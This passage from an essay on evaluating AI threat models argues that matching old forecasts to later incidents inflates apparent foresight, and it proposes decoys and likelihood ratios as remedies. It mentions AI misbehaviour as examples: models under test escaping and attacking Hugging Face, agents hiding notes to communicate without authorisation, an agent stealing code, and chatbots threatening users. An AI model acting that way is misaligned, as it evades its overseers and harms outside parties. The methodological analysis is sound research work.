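Being able to choose among scenarios matters more as a document gets longer. Suppose a report has 40 scenarios, and that each would fit a given incident 5 per cent of the time under a loose rule, even if its authors had no special foresight. Suppose too that the scenarios are independent, so that whether one fits has no bearing on whether another does. The chance that all 40 miss is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13 per cent. The chance that at least one fits is therefore

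1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87 per cent.

If a stricter rule cuts each scenario's chance of fitting to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one match among 40 is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 per cent. In general, *n* independent scenarios that each fit with probability *p* produce at least one match with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 5 and 0.5 per cent figures are illustrative, but lengthening the list has a similar effect for other small values of *p*.

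| Number of scenarios | At least one fit, loose rule (5% each) | At least one fit, strict rule (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 19 | 62% | 9% |
| 40 | 87% | 18% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With 200 scenarios, even the strict rule will produce a match more often than not. Changing the rule midway also makes a match more likely. Someone who applies the strict rule to 40 scenarios, finds nothing, and then relaxes it until something fits has in effect used the loose rule from the start. The chance of a match was therefore 87 per cent, even if the scenario that matched looks specific.

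Choosing an incident to fit a scenario has the same effect as choosing a scenario to fit an incident. The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025. If a scenario has a 0.5 per cent chance of fitting each incident, independently of the others, it has a 99 per cent chance of fitting at least one. An author who searches the database for an incident that confirms an old scenario will probably find one.

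Real scenarios are rarely independent. Several of those from 2018 are about disinformation, for example, and an incident that fits one may well fit the others. This overlap lowers the chance of at least one match. If the 40 scenarios were eight ideas, each written in five nearly identical versions, the chance under the loose rule would fall from 87 to 34 per cent. If all 40 were the same idea, it would be 5 per cent.

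Overlap does not change the average number of matches, which is still two per incident under the loose rule (40 × 5 per cent), but it does make them cluster. With eight ideas in five versions each, most incidents would match nothing, but any incident that matched at all would match about six scenarios on average. A reader who found several matching passages might think the authors had been remarkably prescient, when they had repeated one relevant idea.

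Authors can also raise the chance of a match by spreading their scenarios out so that no incident fits more than one. Twenty scenarios that each cover a different 5 per cent of possible incidents would cover all of them, so one scenario would be certain to match. A list of risk categories with a place for every kind of harm works in this way. Under the strict rule, 40 scenarios have at most a 20 per cent chance of a match by luck (40 × 0.5 per cent), however their authors arrange them.

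### The Bible-code dispute

Threat models are poorly suited to measuring what flexible matching can do on its own, because their writers know the subject and may have real foresight. A better test would use a text whose author could not have known about the later events. A dispute among statisticians in the 1990s involved such a test.

Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, searched the Hebrew text for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals, such as every tenth letter. Any long text contains a great many such words. Witztum et al. claimed that the names of famous rabbis appeared unusually close to the dates of the rabbis' birth or death, even though the rabbis lived long after Genesis was written.

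To test the claim, Witztum and colleagues measured how close the names of 32 rabbis were to the dates, then repeated the measurement after shuffling the dates among the rabbis, a million times in all. The correct pairing put names and dates closer together than almost all the shuffled ones, and they estimated the odds of such a result arising by chance at about 1 in 60,000. The journal *Statistical Science* published the paper as a "challenging puzzle" after its referees could not explain the result. A popular book followed. *The Torah Codes*, a paper by Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, reports that the book's publisher took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* ranking it with the Bible among books that had changed how people see the world.

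McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) explained the result in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* by examining the choices behind the names and dates. A famous rabbi may have many names, much as one American president was John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy, JFK and Mr President. Hebrew spellings vary too. Witztum and colleagues had used fewer than half of the available names, and their paper did not explain how the scholar who compiled them had chosen. They had also written each date in three ways, although Hebrew has at least five others. Each of the three did well on at least one of the team's two lists of rabbis, but none of the other five did.

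The result also depended on very little of the data, so a few favourable spellings could make an ordinary result look miraculous. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most changed the odds from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30, and a single name out of 102 improved the result tenfold.

Bar-Natan and McKay (1997), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, showed that this was possible by producing such a result themselves. In one version of the demonstration, they kept 83 of the names for the same rabbis, removed 20 and added 29, often replacing one valid spelling with another. They ran the test on the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, cut to the length of Genesis. The probability of the result arising by chance came out at one in a million, while the same names produced nothing of interest in Genesis. A Bible scholar who compared the two lists saw "no essential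 difference" between them.

Witztum objected that the original list had followed rules that the new one broke. McKay and colleagues replied that the scholar who prepared the names had set out most of these rules only nine or ten years later, in answer to their questions. By then it was impossible to know whether the rules had determined the list or merely justified it. A matching rule written after an incident has the same problem, even if every clause is reasonable.

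None of this proved that anyone had picked names to suit the result, so McKay and colleagues looked for further evidence. They made many small changes to how the original experiment wrote dates and measured closeness. If the effect were real, such changes should sometimes strengthen the result and sometimes weaken it. Nearly all of them weakened it, which suggests that the published choices suited the data. McKay and colleagues called this "tuning" and declined to speculate about how it had happened. They noted that a choice can look tuned even if nobody tried the alternatives, because tuning one part of an experiment affects the others.

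In the most convincing test, McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian who had not seen the original names, to compile his own list for the same 32 rabbis. With his list, about 23 per cent of shuffled pairings did as well as the correct one, so the correct pairing did not stand out. The figure was 40 per cent for a new set of 26 rabbis, and 25 per cent when Emanuel tried to follow the practices of the first published list.

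The comparison with threat models is limited because whoever wrote Genesis could not have known the rabbis' dates, so every match there came from chance or the choice of names. Someone writing about AI in 2018 could reason about where the technology was heading, and some matches will reflect that. But the dispute shows that a long text, a flexible list of descriptions and a few dozen defensible decisions can together produce odds of one in a million without any foresight. Anyone can test a backtest for this problem by changing each decision slightly and seeing whether the match still holds.

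### Three gradings of AI 2027

Precise predictions leave less room for interpretation when they are matched to later events, but they still leave some. In April 2025 a small forecasting group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress through the end of 2027, with many figures and dates that readers could check. An online review from October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". The forecasters' own assessment in February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was less favourable. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, though most of their qualitative claims were on pace. Later in 2026, an independent tracker counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track.

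| Grader | Items graded | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | Mid-2025 predictions, mainly two test scores | How late each one came true | About a month late |
| AI Futures Project | 15 quantitative predictions, plus qualitative claims | Speed compared with the scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Independent tracker | 53 predictions, some not yet due | Six status labels | 27 of 53 (51%) confirmed, ahead or on track |

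Much of the difference between the first two assessments comes from their dates and what they counted as a score. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The AI Futures Project used a best score of 74.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.1. The October review used 82 per cent, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached on 29 September by making several attempts in parallel and submitting the best. The forecast started from 72 per cent, so it predicted a rise of 13 points. The rise was 2.5 points by the forecasters' own count and 10 by the reviewer's.

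The reviewer made similar choices on OSWorld, a test of computer use. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65 per cent on the original version, and the review compared this with 62 per cent on its successor, OSWorld-Verified. Readers objected that the tests were different. The reviewer replied that a skilled person scores about 70 per cent on both, and that some models had scored higher on the new version and others lower. The argument is reasonable, but the reviewer made it after seeing the scores. The reviewer also took "August" to mean the end of August, which made a late-September result one month late. A commenter took it to mean the middle of August, which made the result six weeks late.

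Even where graders agree on the delay, they can describe it differently. The forecast was only about four months old when August began, so a one-month delay means that four months of predicted progress took five, which is 80 per cent of the predicted speed. The reviewer described the delay as "weeks, not months" in the post and accepted in the comments that this was about 25 per cent slower. The verdicts "substantially vindicated" and "65 per cent of the pace" therefore differ less than their wording suggests.

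The AI Futures Project's figure also depends on how it averaged its results. Seven of its 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The forecasters thought computing power was less informative than measures of what AI can do, so they preferred to average within each category first, which gives about 65 per cent. They published both sets of figures and their reasons.

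The AI Futures Project also had to decide which version of its prediction to grade. One measure was the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Progress was 66 per cent of the pace shown in a graph it had published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104 per cent of the pace in a typical path from the model behind the graph. Another measure was how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had since lowered its estimate for early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a figure, which arguably made the grade too harsh.

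The qualitative claims left more room for judgement. AI 2027 predicted that models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters listed this as a possible counterexample, but a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and the Grok episode was partly prompted. Other claims carried little risk of being wrong. For example, the forecasters said that their passage about companies writing documents to guide their models' behaviour was already true when they published it.

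The tracker covers a wider set of predictions than the forecasters' quantitative grading, including many about safety, security and government. These have tended to come true earlier than the predictions about test scores. For example, the tracker matches Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of unknown software flaws to a development that AI 2027 had placed in early 2027. A grading limited to 2025 would not include it.

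The tracker's total also depends on how its labels are counted. It listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26 per cent. Adding those ahead and on track gives the published 51 per cent, although a prediction that is on track has not come true yet. Leaving out the untestable predictions raises the figure to 61 per cent, and leaving out the emerging ones too raises it to 87 per cent. Someone who wanted to praise or dismiss the scenario could therefore accept every label and still choose a percentage that suited them.

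### Automated matching

Automated text matching applies the same rule to every text, but somebody still has to choose the rule. An embedding model typically converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then calculates how similar two lists are and counts a match if the result is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more matches, just as reading more loosely does.

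Rao and colleagues used such thresholds when they collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. They extracted 3,588 distinct risk statements from about 461,000 cards. To remove near-duplicates during extraction, they treated two statements as the same if they scored at least 75 on a measure of similar wording and their embeddings had a similarity above 0.85. They had calibrated both thresholds on a sample of their data. They then checked the results by hand and found that the automatic method had only partly worked. Further editing reduced the list to 2,863 statements.

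Those thresholds were for comparing one short statement of risk with another. They may not suit comparing a statement of risk with a news story, which differs in length, style and detail. A backtester would have to choose a new threshold, and choosing it after seeing which incidents matched would introduce hindsight. The backtester would also have to decide whether to compare the whole news story or a one-line summary, which again raises the question of how abstractly to describe the incident.

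Comparing texts by meaning can also miss the most important detail, such as who is behind an attack. "A criminal uses an AI model to break into a company" and "an AI model breaks into a company while its developer is testing it" are about the same topic and use many of the same words, so an embedding model would probably rate them as similar. But a threat model that described only the first would have led a security team to watch for criminals rather than for AI models being tested by their developers.

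Rao and colleagues compared risks with real incidents by category rather than by a similarity threshold. A language model assigned each of the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and each of the risks that developers mentioned, to one of seven broad categories, such as "discrimination and toxicity" or "malicious actors and misuse". The researchers then compared the proportions. Malicious use accounted for 22 per cent of incidents but only 4 per cent of the developers' risks, which suggests that developers pay it too little attention.

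Categories suit that purpose, but treating a risk and an incident as a match because they share a category would be a very loose rule. Based on the proportions Rao and colleagues report, a developer's risk and an incident picked at random would share a category about 23 per cent of the time. The categories also overlap. When the researchers tested the language model on risks that people had already sorted, its labels were the same as theirs 83 per cent of the time, and many of the differences involved risks that could reasonably fit either of two categories.

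Some of the risks are too broad for any threshold to fix. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this could lead to many different harms, including the fake video of Wittman and a scam that used fake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada. They recommend that a risk statement at least specify the situation and context in which harm might occur. That would help developers, and it would also help people who later match incidents to risks, because an incident could then contradict the statement.

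Making more comparisons also produces more false matches. Checking 2,863 risks against 869 incidents means about 2.5 million pairs, so a threshold that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 10,000 would produce about 250 false matches. For a single incident, a threshold that wrongly accepted one risk in 1,000 would produce at least one false match 94 per cent of the time, if the risks were independent. A catalogue of that size therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a report with 19 scenarios.

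## How much credit a match deserves

A matching scenario is evidence of foresight only if authors without foresight would have been less likely to write one. Under a loose matching rule, they might have been almost as likely to, so the match would be weak evidence. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match with foresight divided by the probability without it, measures how far a match should change a reader's mind.

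### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the method behind a document has foresight, divided by the chance match rate, which is the probability of a match if the method has no foresight.

likelihood ratio = P(match | foresight) / P(match | no foresight)

A ratio of 1 means the match is no evidence either way. Before checking for a match, a reader estimates the odds that the method has foresight. If there is a match, the reader multiplies those odds by the ratio.

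The imaginary report with 40 scenarios had an 87 per cent chance of matching an incident by luck under the loose rule and an 18 per cent chance under the strict one. Suppose a reader is initially 30 per cent confident that the report's method has foresight, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose also that a method with foresight would match an incident 95 per cent of the time under the loose rule but only 60 per cent under the strict one, because even good forecasters get details wrong.

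| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match with foresight | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of a match without foresight | 87% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.09 | 3.33 |
| Confidence after a match, starting from 30% | 32% | 59% |
| Confidence after a miss, starting from 30% | 14% | 17% |

Because the test is easy to pass, a loose match raises the reader's confidence in the method by only two points, whereas a miss on the same test would have halved it.

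The figures of 30, 95 and 60 per cent are illustrative, and people will disagree about them. But no probability can exceed 100 per cent, so the ratio can never be higher than 1 divided by the chance match rate. If that rate is 87 per cent, even a method certain to match would raise the reader's confidence only from 30 to 33 per cent. If it is 18 per cent, the reader's confidence could rise to at most 70 per cent.

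When a tester checks a document against several unrelated incidents, they multiply the ratios for all the matches and misses. Three strict matches would raise the reader's confidence from 30 to 94 per cent. One strict match and two misses would lower it from 30 to 25 per cent, so a document can describe one incident well and still deserve less trust than it did before the test.

### Measuring the chance match rate with decoys

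The 87 and 18 per cent came from assumed figures for each scenario. In a real backtest, the tester has to measure the chance match rate, which can be done with little effort by scoring decoys, or invented or unrelated incidents, in the same way as the real one. The tester might write 20 descriptions of things that AI systems could have done in the summer of 2026 but didn't, each as long and detailed as the description of the break-in. A judge who doesn't know which incident is real then applies the matching rule to all 21. If the document matches 17 of the 20 decoys, its chance match rate is about 85 per cent.

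Twenty decoys give only a rough estimate of the rate at which decoys match. If four match, the best guess is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. If the method would match 60 per cent of the time with foresight, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 10. With 20 matches among 100 decoys, that range narrows to about 2 to 5.

The choice of decoys matters more than their number. If the decoys are all about biased hiring software and self-driving cars, a report on computer security will match few of them and will look prescient just because it is about security. If every decoy describes a model under test breaking into a slightly different company, a report whose authors foresaw the danger will match them all and get no credit. To find out whether the authors foresaw the route, the tester could use other security incidents involving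 AI, such as a criminal gang using a stolen model or a coding agent deleting a customer's files.

Another version of the test does without a matching rule. The judge reads a document and picks, from ten candidate incidents, the one it describes best. A judge who is only guessing will be right one time in ten. For eight independent documents, the chance of three or more correct picks by luck is

1 − 0.9^8 − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 − 28 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^6 ≈ 4 per cent.

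| Correct picks out of eight | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5% |

Making the judge choose among candidates prevents them from stretching a rule to fit the real incident, because a vague document will fit several candidates about equally well. However, the calculation assumes that only the documents' content points to the right answer. Parapsychologists and their critics argued for years over whether a very similar test met that condition.

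### The remote-viewing dispute

In the 1970s Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, two physicists at the Stanford Research Institute, claimed that some people could describe distant places without using any known sense. They called this remote viewing, and their 1976 paper *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* presented it as a possible new channel of perception. In a typical experiment, one researcher drove to a randomly chosen place near San Francisco while the subject stayed behind and described it into a tape recorder. After nine such trips, a judge visited the places and tried to match each one to a transcript. Judges in these experiments did far better than chance.

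Marks and Kammann (1978) reported in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* that they had repeated the experiments and could not confirm the result. They suspected that the transcripts contained clues to the order of the trips. Marks (1982) described the clues in *Remote Viewing Revisited*. Some transcripts carried dates. In one, an experimenter encouraged the subject by mentioning "3 successes behind you", which identified it as the fourth of the series. In the transcript for a merry-go-round, another subject complained that the departing researcher had said "I'll see you in church", which suggested that the target was the church on the list or somewhere near it.

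For the first series, the judge received a list of the places in the order they were visited. Knowing the order of the transcripts would not have helped if the list had been in random order. Puthoff denied in a 1978 letter that the judge had received an ordered list, then admitted it in a 1980 letter and called it an error. Marks gave the clues and the list to people in New Zealand. Without seeing the descriptions or visiting any of the places, they matched the transcripts as accurately as the original judge had.

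Puthoff and Targ's *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (1979) was a serious reply. It reported that Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, had removed every phrase that might hint at the order and had shuffled both the transcripts and the places. A new judge still matched seven of the nine correctly. Marks and Kammann's own two judges had done no better than chance on five edited transcripts from the series, which Tart attributed to a lack of skill or motivation.

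Tart had chosen the new judge by giving two candidates a trial set of five transcripts. One candidate matched all five and the other only one. Choosing the better judge was legitimate if the editing was thorough, because even a skilled judge can't find information that isn't there. If clues remained, though, Tart may have chosen the candidate who was better at using them. In 1982 Marks was still publicly asking for the original transcripts so that others could evaluate them.

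Puthoff and Targ put the probability of getting seven correct matches by luck at less than 1 in 10,000. But clues that survived the editing could also explain the score. Suppose a reader thinks there was a 5 per cent chance that enough clues survived to produce it. The probability of that score without remote viewing is then about 5 per cent, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 20, however unlikely the score was by luck. The same kind of limit applies to any backtest in which the answer might have leaked to the judge.

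In a backtest of threat models, the incident descriptions are the most likely source of leaks. A real incident tends to have odd, specific details, such as a log of more than 17,000 events, whereas an invented one may be suspiciously neat. One person should therefore write all ten descriptions to the same template and leave out names and dates. The tester can then borrow Marks's idea and ask some judges to pick out the real incident without seeing any threat model. If they succeed much more than one time in ten, the descriptions still reveal which incident is real.

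*Remote Viewing Experiments Through Computer Conferencing* (Vallee, Hastings and Askevold, 1976) illustrates a second problem. Participants across North America typed descriptions of a hidden mineral sample, and five judges compared each description with ten possible minerals. The judges' combined scores favoured the right mineral in 8 of 33 cases, compared with 3.3 expected by chance. The experimenters put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 100, but the binomial formula gives about 1 in 70 for eight or more matches.

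Marks noticed that five of the eight successes involved two minerals, opals and salt. Participants tended to describe something like opals or salt whatever the target was. When the target was one of the other eight minerals, 8 of the 23 descriptions fitted opals or salt best, and only 3 fitted the right mineral, close to the 2.3 expected by chance.

People who write about AI risk have favourite subjects too, such as AI escaping human control. If the break-in is the only escape among the ten candidates, a judge might correctly match all eight documents to it, even if nobody who wrote them knew anything in particular about testing at OpenAI. One shared habit would have produced all eight matches, so they would not be independent and the 4 per cent figure would not apply. Including several escapes among the decoys reduces this problem. It also helps to test the documents against several real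 incidents, each with its own decoys, as the mineral experimenters did by changing the target.

### What a backtest misses when it starts from incidents

Decoys show how easily a document matches things, but the tester still starts from an incident and looks back for warnings, so warnings that no incident followed are never counted. Suppose two reports each have a scenario that matches the break-in, and the deadlines for all their scenarios have passed. Four of the first report's ten scenarios came true, as did four of the second's 200. A tester who starts from the break-in gives each report one hit. A tester who starts from the scenarios finds that 40 per cent of the first report's came true but only 2 per cent of the second's. Anyone who had prepared for everything in the second report would have prepared for 196 things that did not happen.

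Most scenarios have no deadline, which makes false alarms harder to count because the event may not have happened yet. The editors of the AI Incident Database had a similar problem with reports of dangers that had not yet caused a known incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed listing these separately as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". For example, the editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but were waiting for a known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian. Someone who had warned about those checkpoints would have had no incident to point to, whether the system was working well or its mistakes were going unnoticed.

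A threat model can correctly predict a harm and still earn no credit in a backtest if nobody reports the incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, cautions that the AI Incident Database depends on journalism, so it overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. It also misses harms that build up gradually, such as the effects of relying too much on AI in education.

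This bias matters for the break-in at Hugging Face because companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own tests. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 incidents from two public databases by what had gone wrong. Malicious use contributed to 198 and failures of safety guardrails to only 13. They warn that such databases may over-represent sensational harms like deepfakes and under-represent problems in design, development and testing, partly because companies do not have to report these problems.

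The break-in became public in July because the victim, another company, announced it. OpenAI did not publicly describe the warning signs from May until after the break-in. A tester looking in June for public evidence that models escape from test environments would therefore have missed the May episode and might have marked a correct warning as a false alarm.

Uneven reporting can also distort comparisons between threat models. Suppose deepfake fraud and escapes during testing each happen 100 times in a year, and the press reports 50 of the frauds and two of the escapes. A threat model that covered only fraud would match 50 known incidents, and one that covered only escapes would match two, although they were equally right.

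A tester could correct for this by giving more weight to under-reported categories, but would need reliable categories and a rough estimate of how much goes unreported. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a count of 1,366 incidents in the database as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. They found that most entries had only basic details, because the fields for type of harm and cause of failure are optional and editors fill them in inconsistently. They also note that many attacks on AI systems go unreported.

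When people act on a warning, they may prevent the incident that would have matched it, so a backtest can favor warnings that nobody read. Suppose a company reads in March that a model under test might attack an outside firm, and disconnects its test machines from the internet. No attack happens that summer. A tester who starts from incidents will overlook the warning, and one who starts from scenarios may count it as a false alarm, even though it might have prevented an attack.

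To credit such warnings fairly, the tester has to look for other evidence. The company may have recorded why it disconnected the machines, and its logs may show agents trying to use the missing connection. The tester can also compare the company with others that ignored the same warning, though they may differ in other ways. Without such evidence, the tester should record the result as unknown. Otherwise any author whose predictions failed could claim to have prevented the disaster.

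### Prediction against accommodation

A backtest gives credit to a scenario written in 2025 but none to an identical one written in August 2026. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether dates should matter like this. They say a theory accommodates a fact if someone designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it rather than accommodated it.

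The opposing view is that support depends only on the logical relation between the theory and the evidence, along with background knowledge, so it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who thought successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar", and to John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes explained that prediction seems special because people who propose a theory before seeing the facts usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason gives the theory its extra support.

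Patrick Maher used a thought experiment in 1988 to argue that a successful prediction deserves more credit than a theory fitted to known results. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method, while the first has only shown that they can report what they saw.

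Marc Lange's variation suggests that the date doesn't make the difference. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both people say the next will be tails. Now they seem about equally trustworthy, because anyone can see the pattern in the results and needn't rely on the person who found it.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain when prediction should matter. Scientific measurements contain random errors. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it will then follow the errors as well as the real pattern and will predict new points badly. This is overfitting. Statisticians guard against it by penalising complexity. One standard measure, the Akaike Information Criterion, scores a family of curves as

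log P(data | best-fitting curve) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny built her theory on part of the data and predicted the rest, whereas Annie saw all the data before building hers. If an outsider can see both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data. But if the outsider can't see the theories, or doesn't know how the scientists built them, only Penny's success is evidence against overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober don't say how often real science resembles each case.

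They also give an example in which accommodation is harmless. Someone measures a desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that its width is between 149 and 151. The conclusion is sound even though it comes entirely from the measurement. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, reply that such examples involve inferring a fact from a measurement, which is very different from testing a theory.

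Threat modelling is much more like Annie's position than like measuring a desk. Someone who applies a method after the break-in has many choices, which work rather like adjustable parameters, and only one incident to fit. Nobody has a formula for the penalty for these choices, so an outsider can't calculate how much credit the fit deserves. A document dated before the incident is useful for the same reason as Penny's prediction, because whoever wrote it could not have adjusted their choices to fit an incident that had not happened.

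Keynes's view still holds for many of the claims in a threat model. An explanation of the break-in written in August 2026 may be better supported than anything from 2025, because the people who wrote it had the logs. A security team deciding what to fix should use it, regardless of when it was written. But it offers almost no evidence that an author or method is reliable enough to foresee the next incident.

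It may be unclear whether knowledge of an incident influenced a document, for example if its authors revised it in July 2026. For the similar problem in science, Douglas and Magnus sensibly suggest presuming accommodation and giving the evidence whatever weight it has on that basis.

Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that a scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to fake or massage data to fit it. If the data came before the theory, nobody could have altered them to support it. Similarly, a researcher who has warned for years about AI escaping control may be tempted to describe an ambiguous event as an escape. Someone with no forecast to defend should therefore write the description of the incident used in a backtest.

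### Credit for coarse warnings

Strict rules favor detailed predictions, so they can give too little credit to people who warned only that AI systems might escape their developers' control. Karl Popper argued that a successful prediction should count only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not accept the theory would have expected something else. Alan Musgrave later proposed judging a prediction against the best rival theory of the time. On both accounts, even a quite general claim can earn credit, provided that well-informed people rejected it.

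The likelihood ratio can express this if its denominator is the probability that rivals gave to the event. Suppose one group of experts said there was a 30 per cent chance that a model would attack an outside company without being told to by the end of 2026, and their rivals said 2 per cent. If the attack happens, the ratio is 15, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now be about 94 per cent confident in the first. If the rivals had said 25 per cent, the ratio would be only 1.2. A vague claim that others disputed can therefore be better evidence of foresight than a detailed scenario that everyone found plausible.

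By this standard, anyone who predicted in 2017 that criminals would use AI for hacking deserves little credit, because most people surveyed at that year's Black Hat conference already expected it. Those who predicted that a model would attack an outside company on its own initiative could deserve much more, depending on what sceptics said beforehand. After the break-in, some sceptics argued that it was unsurprising with safeguards off. If they were already writing this in June, the people who warned of such an attack knew nothing that the sceptics did not. If they were instead writing in June that models would never do this, the warning was a real success, and the sceptics' later lack of surprise may be hindsight bias.

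A match on a disputed claim deserves extra credit only if the rivals who denied it were well informed, since almost any claim has somebody who denies it. Their denials need dates too. The tester also has to count the disputed claims that the group behind the match got wrong. A group that made 20 disputed predictions and was right about one may have had no more insight than its rivals, who were right about the other 19.

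Philosophers have objected that comparing theories with their rivals makes a theory's support depend on which rivals existed at the time. If someone later thinks of another theory that explains the same fact, the first theory's success looks less impressive. The objection is fair when such successes are used to show that a theory is true, but it matters less in a backtest, where the question is whether some people foresaw more than others who had the same information.

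The credit covers only the general claim. Correctly warning that a model might attack an outside company does not count as predicting that the target would be Hugging Face or that the attack would start from a customer's application at Modal. But a developer could have disconnected its test machines from the internet without knowing those details.

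## Asking what a method would have found

Often nobody wrote a document before the incident that a tester could score, and supporters of a method argue instead that it would have revealed the danger if someone had used it. Using the method now to see whether it leads to the incident yields only retrodictions.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes a claim from Google about a safety method called STPA. Two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and Google says the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if done up front. That is strong evidence for the method if the engineers did not know about those incidents when they looked for defects, but much weaker evidence if they did. The claim also assumes that someone would have fixed the defects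 in time.

### Where the outcome gets in

STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence, where accidents often come from the way parts of a system interact, even when each part works as designed. It has four stages:

1. Analysts draw a boundary around the system. They list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses.
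2. They map who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if it happens at all, if it happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

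Mylius demonstrated the method on an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. In one unsafe action, the safety team delays shutting the agent down after an attempted theft. In the loss scenario, the team delays because of commercial pressure to finish the research.

Knowing the outcome can influence a re-run as soon as the analysts draw the system's boundary. Mylius put the AI company inside the boundary and the internet outside, and covered the agent's everyday use but not the testing before it. All six listed losses were to the AI company. These were reasonable choices for a demonstration, and Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others. But analysts who made the same choices in June 2026 would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in, in which models under test attacked another company. Someone repeating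 the analysis in August would include the tests, the internet and the companies that host test data, and could defend each addition as good practice.

Analysts also have to supply the list of hazards. Mylius assumed that an earlier threat model had produced a list of 18, and followed one of them, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. If a tester adds "an agent under test attacks an outside company to get the answers" as a nineteenth, the incident is in the analysis from the start, so finding it at the end doesn't show that the method would have found it.

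The choice of people matters in a similar way. In June, a company might have invited a few of its own security engineers and AI researchers. In August, it would make sure to include someone who runs hacking evaluations and someone who knows how isolated test machines get their software. Both would be sensible choices, but the company would be making them because of the incident.

An analyst also has to decide where to stop searching. The control actions in Mylius's analysis are numbered up to at least 24, so asking four questions about each gives at least 96 boxes to fill, some with several entries. Mylius developed loss scenarios for only four unsafe actions, chosen to show a range. In one of them, the agent hides notes in ordinary files so that it can remember things between tasks. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between its agents often began in much the same way, with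 one agent leaving a note for itself and others coming across it. An analyst who knows this would go straight to that box, extend the scenario until the agents in it were sharing notes, and stop. In 2025 an analyst had no particular reason to spend longer on that box than on the others.

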